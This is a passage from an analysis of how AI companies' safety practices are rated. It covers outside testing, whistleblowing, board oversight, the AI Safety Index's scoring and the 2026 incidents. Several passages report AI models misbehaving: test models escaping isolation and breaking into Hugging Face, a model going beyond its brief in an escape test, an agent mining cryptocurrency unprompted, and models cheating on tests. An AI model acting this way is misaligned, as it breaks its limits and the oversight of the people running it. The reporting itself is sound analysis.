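OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on a tester's results, but a tester that earns much of its income from one developer may still worry about getting the next contract. When the institute asked about independence, OpenAI listed CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependence on it. It listed Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular only as having no governance ties. A rater should give somewhat more weight to results from the first three, although this difference does not show that the others' results are biased, and company auditors work under a similar arrangement.

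The right to publish may matter more than the money. Anyone can test a released OpenAI model and publish the results, but testers who see a model before release sign a confidentiality agreement and need OpenAI's approval to publish. METR has published such findings and noted that it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to OpenAI's review. Anthropic also reviews testers' reports and may redact them. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of testers' findings and has the final say on the wording. Some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private.

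A company's summary of an outside test is weaker evidence than the tester's own report, even if both are favourable, because a reader of the summary can't tell whether the company left out the tester's main reservation.

Outsiders who test a model do not necessarily check the company's own tests. The Future of Life Institute found no company that had hired outsiders to verify its dangerous-capability evaluations and its interpretation of them. Illinois will partly address this by requiring audits from 2028. The institute also found no trials of whether any of the nine flagship models helps real people do dangerous work. Panoplia Laboratories has shown that such trials are possible by running one in a physical laboratory. It compared novices who could use AI models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped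 pay for the trial.

After release, companies can pay outsiders to look for faults. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works on a wide range of harmful biological questions, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar one in GPT-5.5. Both require participants to keep their findings confidential. xAI pays for ordinary security flaws but excludes problems with how its models behave.

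### Testing that comes too late

The outside tests of GPT-5.5 ended too late to cover OpenAI's early internal use of the model. The institute's summary treats OpenAI as the only company to disclose whether outside tests finished before internal use began, but the institute's evidence sheet records that Meta's outside tests finished before broad internal use.

OpenAI wrote in its survey answers that strong hacking skills could make a model risky to use internally, because a model inclined to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company might succeed. It also described a monitoring system that reads the full conversations of its standard internal coding agents and alerts staff to suspicious actions.

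Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that the models ran without the systems that automatically review and block risky activity. This was not standard coding work. The survey answer described a real safeguard, but a reader would not have learned of this exception from it.

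Tests before release also miss models that a company never plans to release, such as the one that, according to OpenAI, carried out most of the Hugging Face breach. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover that model either. Outside evaluators who work with a company throughout training, as some have begun to do, could see such models much earlier.

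### Whistleblowing policies

Employees see test results and internal arguments that outside testers do not. A whistleblowing policy sets out where they can report a danger and protects them from punishment for doing so. In an earlier edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company to have published such a policy. By 2026, Anthropic had also published one, and Google and Meta had described theirs in surveys.

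The institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, drawn partly from European law and international standards. Items with no information scored zero. These are the five highest-scoring companies.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Ways to report, and who may use them | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
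| Investigation of reports | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

The first three have nearly equal overall scores but different weaknesses. Only Anthropic earned full marks for letting an investigator exchange messages with someone who reports anonymously. Suppose an engineer at Tarn, the hypothetical company that tested an early version of its model and released a different one, reports this anonymously. The investigator needs to ask her which version she means and who approved it, and if he can't reply to her, the case may go no further.

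OpenAI earned full marks for acknowledging reports within a week and giving feedback within three months, while Anthropic scored zero on both. Anthropic and Meta both scored zero on providing a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, who have the most power to suppress them.

California's SB 53 fills some of these gaps. It requires an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates for anyone who files a report. It also protects employees who tell the authorities about a breach of the law or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee worried about a lesser harm, such as a chatbot that encourages users' delusions, would probably need protection from elsewhere.

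### How companies treat critics

A policy that protects employees who speak out is of little use if they expect the company to punish them anyway. Meta scored fairly well on paper, but it obtained an emergency arbitration ruling against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote a critical memoir. She had signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left. The ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, after a dispute over similar terms at OpenAI.

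Individual cases are often hard to interpret, and a rater who counts every complaint as proven will make mistakes. OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026 after she had opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT, but the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination. A Google employee in London claimed that the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager's misconduct, but a judge dismissed all three of her claims.

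A lack of complaints is just as hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and its reviewers disagreed about whether to count this in the companies' favour. Employees may have had nothing to report or been too frightened to speak up.

### What a resignation can prove

A resignation shows that someone no longer wanted to work at a company. It is better evidence of a safety problem if the employee gave up money to leave, worked closely on the matter she complains about and makes a claim that others can check. Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI in 2024 was useful because it concerned his team's access to computing power, which reporters could ask other employees about. Someone who says a company has "lost its way" may be equally sincere, but the claim is too vague to check.

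Even a well-informed employee who leaves over safety can be wrong about the risk, and colleagues who stayed may have seen the same evidence and judged it differently. Many who leave also have reasons to keep quiet, including shares they still hold, so some will never say that they left over safety. Some of those who do cite safety will also have had a better job offer.

The number of departures means little without a normal rate to compare it with. If a tenth of a company's staff leave every year, a safety team of 20 would typically lose about two. The chance of losing eight or more would be about 1 in 2,400 if people decided independently. But colleagues often leave together, as when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, so a rater should find out what the people who left did next before concluding that something was wrong.

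### Who can overrule the executives?

A warning from an employee or tester is more useful if someone besides the chief executive can act on it. Google and Meta are ordinary companies with a duty to shareholders. The Future of Life Institute could not tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes, and its reviewers noted that Meta's safety framework gives the board no power over such decisions.

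Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. A separate trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company, gradually gains the right to choose most of the board. Anthropic calls the arrangement experimental, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change it.

OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, controlled by a non-profit foundation. The foundation's safety committee oversees safety across the company, but executives below it can override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the risks of new models. The institute's first recommendation to OpenAI was to end that power.

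A board's legal power may not be enough in practice. OpenAI's non-profit board had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and did so in November 2023, but it could not run the company without its employees and investors. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within a week, with a largely new board.

A company can also easily lose a legal status without anyone noticing. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024, but a year later it was still describing itself as one in court.

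### Incidents in 2026

Incidents can show whether safeguards work outside a test. The table covers cases that became public in 2026, some of which rest on allegations.

| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: models under test broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 26 May for earlier escapes; 20 July for its role in the breach | By 21 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July |
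| OpenAI: mass shooting by a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, Canada | 2026 | Staff had reportedly flagged the user's conversations at least eight months earlier | It did not alert police beforehand | Press reports |
| Anthropic: an early Mythos model went further than asked in an escape test | By April | During the test | No outside victims reported | Anthropic, in April |
| Anthropic: alleged role in the Minab school strike | 28 February | Unclear; it has neither confirmed nor denied involvement | Unclear | *The Washington Post* |
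| Google: death of a Gemini user | October 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | His father's lawsuit, in March |
| Meta: romantic chatbots available to minors (alleged) | Before 2026 | Staff had allegedly given repeated warnings | Unclear | Court filings unsealed in January |

The company was clearly the first to tell the public in only one of these six cases, a test on its own premises. Someone relying on company reports would have learned about the others late or not at all.

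OpenAI had a chance to prevent the Hugging Face breach. Metz and Stone report that models meant to stay in an isolated test environment had reached the internet by 26 May, and that an internal team noticed. OpenAI let the evaluation continue, according to Constantin. More than six weeks later, the models broke into Hugging Face and downloaded source code and other information. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites people familiar with the matter who said a talented human would have needed a couple of weeks for the same hack.

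Ratings with a fixed cut-off date can also miss incidents that are not yet public. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, eight days after OpenAI's team noticed the escapes. Its panel could not have known about them and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of the company's outside testing.

The Tumbler Ridge case involved a decision about a user, not a model acting on its own. Twelve OpenAI employees reportedly considered the user an imminent danger to others and recommended telling the police, but the company banned the account instead. The user opened another and later killed eight people. OpenAI first said the account had not met its threshold for a credible or imminent plan. Altman later apologised, and the company made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible. The employees' warning matters more than the ban because it suggests the company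 had the relevant information and misjudged it.

### Harm to users

Families have sued several companies over deaths they blame on chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine have amended their suit against OpenAI to allege intentional misconduct, citing the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Another couple alleges that ChatGPT told their 19-year-old son that a fatal combination of drugs was safe. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that it has since replaced the version the son used.

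In a lawsuit against Google, Joel Gavalas alleges that Gemini drove his 36-year-old son to suicide by simulating a romantic relationship. Google says that Gemini made clear it was an AI and referred the son to a crisis line many times. Google was also a defendant in five suits over the chatbot company Character.AI, including one about the suicide of a 14-year-old. The parties settled those five suits in 2026, so no court decided who was at fault.

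Lawsuits can reveal documents that no survey would obtain. Filings unsealed in New Mexico's case against Meta allege that Mark Zuckerberg personally approved minors' access to romantic and sexual chatbots, despite warnings from the company's safety staff. If true, this would be evidence of recklessness. Meta says the state's attorney general chose documents selectively. A jury later ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children on its platforms generally. Meta had asked the court to bar any mention of AI chatbots, so the verdict is weak evidence about them.

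The evidence about xAI's chatbot Grok depends less on internal documents, because much of Grok's output was public. Researchers estimated that Grok created about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 of children. On 4 January 2026, xAI responded by warning users who made illegal content. On 15 January, it announced that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reporters then found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. Three teenagers have since sued, alleging that Grok used their photographs to produce sexual abuse material.

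### Why a careful company may report more incidents

A company's public incident count depends on how many incidents it has, how many of them it notices and how many of those it discloses. The company with the fewest public incidents may therefore not deserve the best mark. The following example uses invented numbers.

| Company | Actual incidents | Share it detects | Share of those it discloses | Incidents reported |
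|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80% | 90% | About 7 |
| B | 30 | 20% | 30% | About 2 |
| B, after improving | 30 | 40% | 60% | About 7 |

Suppose company A has a third as many incidents as company B but reports four times as many. If B doubles both the share of incidents it detects and the share of those it discloses, its reported incidents will quadruple even though its models are no more dangerous than before. A rater who penalised B for the increase would give companies a reason to stop looking for incidents.

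Incidents that outsiders discover can help correct this bias. Suppose an auditor sees a company's private list of 12 incidents, and outsiders have independently found 10, four of which are on the list. The company noticed 40% of the incidents that outsiders found. If it noticed the same share of all its incidents, the true total is about 12 / 0.4, or 30. The estimate will be too low if large incidents are easier for everyone to notice, because the two lists will then overlap more than they would by chance.

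How a company discovers an incident is also informative. During a training run at Alibaba, an AI agent diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining without instructions. The company's firewall, not the research team, detected this, and the researchers described it in a paper. At DeepSeek, outside researchers found an exposed database with more than a million records, including users' conversations. They struggled to report it because the company had no security contact. DeepSeek secured the database within about half an hour of their warning but never replied.

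### What to look for in an incident

A rater can learn more from how a company handled its incidents, including how quickly it acted, than from how many it had. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. A rater should measure the delay from the event as well as from when the company noticed it. Otherwise, a company that never noticed escapes like those in May would look quicker than OpenAI.

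OpenAI disclosed its role much faster than it acted on the warnings. It told the public the day after it traced the attack to its own agents, and by then Hugging Face had already announced the breach.

Outside accounts make it easier to judge whether a company's own is complete. In July, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and referred to a more capable, unreleased model. A person familiar with the matter told Business Standard about a third model, which was misaligned. In its longer August report, OpenAI included the May warnings and admitted that some "could have triggered an earlier response". That admission counts in OpenAI's favour because it gave critics their best evidence. Anthropic's 2025 report on an espionage campaign that had used its Claude Code tool was less satisfactory. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations, but critics said it published too little technical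 detail for others to verify its claims.

A rater can check whether a correction worked by looking for the same fault later. In February 2025, an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its answers, led Grok to censor political content. In May, another unauthorised change led it to make racially charged statements. xAI then published the prompts and promised to keep them up to date, which let outsiders look for further changes. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that xAI had last updated them in December 2025.

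## How are the marks combined, and do the ratings agree?

To turn evidence about a company into a grade, raters must decide how much a good whistleblowing policy counts compared with a missed warning. So two raters who agree on every fact can still rank the companies differently. The AI Safety Index is a good example because it publishes its evidence and most of its method.

### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

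For the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on serious incidents and on military use. Its staff gathered public documents, press reports and benchmark results, and on 20 April they emailed the nine companies a survey. On 3 June they gave the evidence to seven reviewers from universities and non-profits.

Each reviewer graded the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company one letter per domain rather than a score for each of the 37 indicators. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked. Suppose four reviewers gave a company a B, a B-, a C+ and a C for governance. On the institute's scale those letters count as 3.0, 2.7, 2.3 and 2.0, and the company's governance score is their average, 2.5. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so governance adds 2.5 / 6, or about 0.42.

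These are the results, with the number of indicators in each domain in brackets.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment (6) | Current harms (9) | Safety frameworks (4) | Existential safety (4) | Governance (4) | Information sharing (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
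| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Its four indicators together make up a sixth of the total, and so do the ten indicators for information sharing. An existential safety indicator therefore counts, on average, two and a half times as much as an information sharing one.

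Reviewers can choose their own weights, which lets them respond to something unusually serious but can also lead to uneven treatment. According to the institute, reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral also seek defence partnerships. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C+ means the reviewers agreed or some gave a B and others a D.

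The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's grade, because it fills gaps in the public record and is itself one of the indicators for information sharing. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, and fell from fourth to seventh. Its record on sexual images also counted against it, so the missing survey explains at most part of the fall.

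According to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute calls the index biannual and published the previous winter edition on 2 December 2025. The next winter edition had not appeared by 4 December 2026, so the July grades were still the latest.

### C or C+ for OpenAI?

The 2026 report gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The table is probably right, because a C+ is worth 2.3 and the institute seems to round down, although it does not state a rule. All 17 overall grades in the last two tables fit this explanation. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI got a C+ for 2.31, and Alibaba Cloud got a D- for 0.98, just short of the 1.0 needed for a D.

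Two of the institute's findings, that no company scored above a C+ and that three companies failed, depend on how it rounds. If it had rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have received a B- and OpenAI a C+. xAI and DeepSeek would each have received a D-, and only Mistral would have failed.

Small differences of opinion can matter too, because five of the nine companies are within 0.05 of a grade boundary. Google DeepMind kept its C by 0.01. If four reviewers graded one of the six domains and one of them had given the company a C- instead of a C, its overall score would have dropped by 0.3 / (4 × 6), or about 0.01, which might have lowered its overall grade to a C-.

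### Recalculating the ranking

Readers who disagree with the institute's weights can recalculate the ranking from the letter grades for each domain. The results are approximate because each letter covers a range of scores. The table shows each company's average across all six domains, its average without the current harms domain, its average with each domain weighted by number of indicators, and its lowest grade.

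| Company | All six domains | Without current harms | Weighted by indicators | Weakest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.52 | 2.68 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.19 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.94 | 2.10 | D |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.06 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.76 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.84 | F |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.49 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.36 | F |
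| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 | F |

Every company's score in the first column is lower than its official score, as we'd expect if the institute rounds down. The first column also puts Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai. Officially Z.ai is ahead by only 0.01, so the two are effectively tied.

The order of the top four hardly depends on the weights. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's, so no set of weights can reverse that order using the published letters. The unrounded scores allow one exception. They put OpenAI slightly ahead of Anthropic on risk assessment, so a rater who gave that domain almost all the weight could rank OpenAI first.

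The weights matter more lower in the ranking. Without current harms, xAI's letter grades put it above Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. The official scores allow a better estimate. xAI's 0.65 means its six domain scores add up to 3.9. If the institute rounds down, an F for current harms is a score between 0 and 0.7, so xAI's other five scores average between 0.64 and 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.66 to 0.72 for Z.ai and 0.64 to 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud. xAI may therefore be ahead of both, but the published figures don't show whether it is.

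Giving current harms more weight has the opposite effect. If they made up about 40% of the total instead of 17%, and the other domains shared the rest equally, Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta. A school choosing a chatbot might reasonably use weights like these, since Meta's D- reflects its record on children's safety.

An average also lets a company make up for a serious weakness with an unrelated strength. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing helps to offset its D+ for existential safety, but publishing a model's instructions doesn't help anyone control a more advanced model. A rater could instead grade each company by its weakest domain. Anthropic and OpenAI would then tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six companies would fail. But this method ignores every other domain, so it gives Meta and Mistral the same grade, although Meta has published a safety framework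 and detailed risk tests and Mistral has published neither.

The overall score can also hide changes over time. Anthropic's score barely moved, from 2.67 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to 2.66 in the summer edition, but its grade changed in all six domains. Four grades rose, while risk assessment fell from a B to a C+ and information sharing from an A- to a B+. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta raised its overall score. Some of these changes may come from the index itself, because the institute added the two new indicators to the current harms domain and a new member joined the panel.

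### Where to draw the line

The index does not sort companies into responsible and irresponsible ones. Readers who want to do that have to choose a cut-off, and the result depends heavily on where they set it.

| Lowest grade that counts as responsible | Companies that qualify |
|---|---|
| B- | None |
| C+ | Anthropic |
| C | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| D+ or D | The same three and Meta |
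| D- | The same four, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud |

The widest gap between neighbouring scores is the 0.69 points between Google DeepMind and Meta. A dividing line in the middle of that gap is the least likely to misclassify a company because of a small grading error. The gap shows that the top three companies are well ahead of the rest, but it doesn't show that they are careful enough. The panel thought that even these three had no credible plan for controlling the systems they are building.

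### AI Lab Watch's weighted scorecard

AI Lab Watch gave each category a fixed weight. Information sharing counted for 8% of the total, less than half its share in the AI Safety Index. xAI scored 28% in that category, which added 2.2 points to its overall percentage, and Anthropic scored 35%, which added 2.8. The difference in their information-sharing scores changed the gap between their totals by only about half a point.

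Publishing the weights lets readers substitute their own, but the scores were one person's judgement. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then displayed so many numbers, Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and that more cautious designs would fail to convey a lot of real information. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped readers find the categories where companies differed most.

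Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. The question applies to any rater who uses percentages. A score of 100% could mean that a company is doing everything needed to make its models safe, or only that it is doing everything the rater thought of. If nobody knows how to make very advanced AI safe, a company could score 100% in the second sense and still be dangerous.

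Stein-Perlman also started a companion site on companies' tests for dangerous capabilities, because he knew of almost no other analysis of those tests. He last updated both sites in September 2025, so neither covers the models, incidents or policy changes of 2026.

### How closely the ratings agree

The table ranks only the five companies that appear in both editions of the index, in SaferAI's 2025 ratings of safety frameworks, and in the December 2025 transparency index.

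| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, 2025 | Transparency index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The July 2026 ranking has a rank correlation of 90% with both SaferAI's ranking and the transparency index's. Those two agree less with each other, at 70%. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, and only five of those have a correlation of 90% or more with a given ranking, so a random ranking would match this closely about 4% of the time. Not every comparison puts Anthropic first, since OpenAI beat it by one indicator out of 30 in the study of the White House commitments.

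The 4% would be strong evidence if the raters had worked independently, but they share some of their evidence. The institute's safety frameworks domain, which is a sixth of its overall grade, draws on SaferAI's work, and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research contributed to one of the institute's four indicators for existential safety. The top four stay in the same order without the safety frameworks domain, so borrowing from SaferAI cannot explain all of the agreement.

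All the raters also depend on what companies publish about themselves. If a company described its tests misleadingly in a system card, several ratings could be wrong in the same way, and their agreement would make the error look more credible.

### Scope, measurement and weights

Investors have had a similar problem for longer, because agencies that rate companies' environmental and social conduct often disagree. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), the economists Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six such agencies and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their ratings. They traced the disagreement to three causes:

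- scope: the agencies rate different things
- measurement: they rate the same thing but judge it differently
- weights: they disagree about how much each thing matters

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%.

An invented example shows how to separate the three. Two raters assess Tarn, the company that skipped its outside tests. The first gives it 80 for testing and 40 for governance and counts them equally, for a total of 60. The second gives it 50 for testing and 40 for governance, and also scores disclosure, at 20. It weights these scores at 60%, 15% and 25%, for a total of 41. We can get from 60 to 41 in three steps.

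| Step | Tarn's total | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The first rater's total | 60 | |
| Measurement: use the second rater's 50 for testing | 45 | −15 |
| Weights: count testing four times as much as governance | 48 | +3 |
| Scope: add disclosure, at a quarter of the total | 41 | −7 |

Most of the gap comes from measurement, so a reader trying to decide between the two totals should look at why the raters judged Tarn's testing so differently. Arguing about weights would be a waste of time. (Taking the steps in another order would change the split a little.)

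Nobody has published a similar breakdown for ratings of AI companies, but all three causes are visible. Differences in scope are easiest to see in the ratings of individual models. Artificial Analysis leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy for now, because the right answer often depends on judgement or context. Gray Swan's tracker covers ideological bias and manipulative design, as well as cheating on tests. iAfrica reports cheating rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, a difference that a rating based only on refusals would miss.

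The ratings of Google DeepMind and Meta are an example of disagreement over measurement. SaferAI scored Meta's safety framework one point higher than Google DeepMind's in 2025, but the institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C- in 2026. Both used the same indicators, so scope cannot explain the reversal. The panel may have judged the frameworks differently from SaferAI, or it may have responded to changes in them, since Google DeepMind had added sections on manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment.

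Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company seemed to influence the scores it gave the company on particular topics. Similarly, a reviewer who already thinks of Anthropic as the careful AI company may read an ambiguous passage in its system card more generously than the same passage in xAI's. The institute could check for this by having a second panel grade some of the evidence with company names removed, although experts would probably recognise many of the documents.

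### Are the ratings fair to Chinese developers?

The three Chinese companies all failed on risk assessment and existential safety. This may be because American companies publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies answer mainly to regulators. China's binding rules require companies to register algorithms, label AI-generated content and pass security assessments before release. Regulators can fine companies up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and can also suspend a service. A company could do a lot of the work these rules require without publishing anything a foreign rater would see.

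The Future of Life Institute tried to allow for this by giving its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Chinese companies also get better grades where the index relies less on what they publish. For current harms, where four of the nine indicators are benchmark results, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C-, well ahead of Meta and xAI.

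But the institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly deals with the most extreme risks. A draft standard from Shanghai lists dangers such as self-replicating models and help with biological weapons, but it requires tests only for help with cyberattacks, and it is not in force. Shenzhen has a binding rule on assessing high-risk AI, but it does not apply to these three companies, which are based elsewhere. One reviewer called relying entirely on the government's guidance "complete passivity".

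Unpublished tests would also have to be very good to change the ranking much. If Z.ai had privately assessed its risks well enough to earn a C+ (2.3 points), the grade the three leaders got, its overall score would rise from 0.88 to at most 1.26, below Meta's 1.32. A fairer rating could still mark a domain "no evidence" when a company has published nothing, and keep F for companies whose practices reviewers have seen and found inadequate. A government buyer could then ask Z.ai for the missing evidence instead of assuming it doesn't exist.

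### Are they fair to open-weights developers?

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all release open weights, and all are in the bottom five of the index. It is hard to say how much their openness contributed, because three of the four are Chinese and three did not answer the survey, which may also have affected their ratings. Mistral missed a chance to explain why the framework did not suit it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told AFP that the institute had contacted the company "many, many times", according to NDTV.

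Mistral is also the only European company in the index, so its last place tells us very little about European developers in general.

Openness has a more direct effect on ratings of models. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include. It runs open models on its own computers without safety filters, because someone who downloads a model to misuse it would not install any. This is fair if the aim is to find out what a criminal could do with the model. It is less useful to a bank that plans to run an open model behind its own filters, because those filters will make the model safer than its score suggests.

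Gray Swan also found open models generally easier to manipulate. In its test of hidden instructions, attackers succeeded against an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. Raters could give each open model two scores, one for the model alone and one for the model with the filters its developer recommends. The first would show what the developer has made available to criminals, and the second would show what a careful customer can expect.

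## Do ratings change what developers do, and who checks the raters?

Most groups that grade AI developers hope to influence the companies as well as describe them accurately. The researchers who scored six companies' safety policies in 2023 wanted the companies to compete for better marks. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that the institute's survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". There is fair evidence that ratings get AI companies to publish more, but very little that they make companies more careful. Research on other industries suggests that ratings and audits can change conduct, and that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the raters and auditors.

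### How a rating could change a company

If a hospital group refuses to buy AI from any company with a grade below C, a company with a D loses sales until it improves. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that some developers said they took part in the index because customers had asked how transparent their products were. Governments are especially large customers and could require disclosure in their contracts without passing a new law.

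Recruits can put similar pressure on a company that competes for scarce engineers. Investors may do the same if they expect lawsuits to follow a bad grade, and a regulator with few inspectors might send them to the companies with the lowest marks. Even without outside pressure, a bad grade can embarrass executives into making changes, because they dislike finishing behind a rival. A rating can also help employees who already want a change. For example, a manager who has failed to get a whistleblowing policy approved can try again by showing that three competitors have one.

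Each of these routes can fail. Customers will only leave over a bad grade if they know about it, care about it and have an alternative. A company with the best programming model may lose very few customers over an F.

### What the AI evidence shows

The best-documented case is the transparency index, which scored eight developers in both October 2023 and May 2024. All eight improved, by 19 points on average, although AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI only one.

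But developers wrote their own reports only for the second edition, so a company could gain points just by sending in a document that the researchers had missed in the first. Companies also disclosed information that had not been public, which added 14.2 points to the average score of the 14 developers in the 2024 edition. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, but without this new information it would have been about 44. About two-thirds of the rise came from what companies disclosed while the researchers were scoring them.

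This is good evidence that asking developers to disclose more works. For example, AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process. The evidence that the public scores of 2023 shamed anyone into being more open is weaker, because there was no comparison group of unscored developers. The nearest substitute is the six developers that joined in 2024. They averaged 57.5, only about a point less than the eight that had been scored before. If the earlier scores had made much difference, we would expect a larger gap.

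The comparison is rough because the newcomers volunteered and could read the 2023 criteria before they replied. Half of them also submitted open-weight models, which tended to score higher. Some of the gains didn't last, since AI21 Labs had stopped making some of its disclosures by 2025.

Bommasani and colleagues also describe an earlier study with a better comparison. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii, and found that their accuracy differed greatly between demographic groups. A year later, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji tested the three again and added systems from Amazon and Kairos. The original three companies had reduced the differences considerably, while the differences in Amazon's and Kairos's systems were about as large as those found in the original three in 2017.

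That suggests public criticism made the companies act, since a general improvement in the technology should have helped all five. But there were only five companies, and they were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The fault was also easy to measure, unlike most of what raters want to know about frontier developers.

The evidence that the AI Safety Index changes what developers do is weaker. Tegmark pointed out to Axios that more than half of the companies answered the latest survey, after little or no interest at first, and said this "shows that they care". But xAI stopped answering in 2026, and companies earn credit in the index for replying, so a reply may show only that they care about the grade. Tegmark also has an interest in believing that the index works. Several companies did publish fuller safety frameworks between editions, but American and European laws were about to require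 them to.

### What would show that a rating caused a change

A convincing test would compare otherwise similar companies, only some of which have public grades. Suppose a rater randomly chose five of ten developers to grade publicly and graded the other five in secret. A year later, four of the publicly graded companies and two of the others have improved. If publishing the grades had no effect, chance would still produce a result at least that favourable about 26% of the time. There are too few frontier developers for this design to detect anything but a very large effect.

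A rater could learn more by randomising which practices it scores instead of which companies. It could draw up 100 indicators, publish and score a random 50, and privately record how companies did on the rest. If the rating works, companies should improve more on the published indicators. The rater could also use the hidden indicators to check whether companies were improving only the practices it scores. For example, a company might start reporting its tests for biological weapons, which the rater scores, while its reporting on chemical weapons stayed as poor as before.

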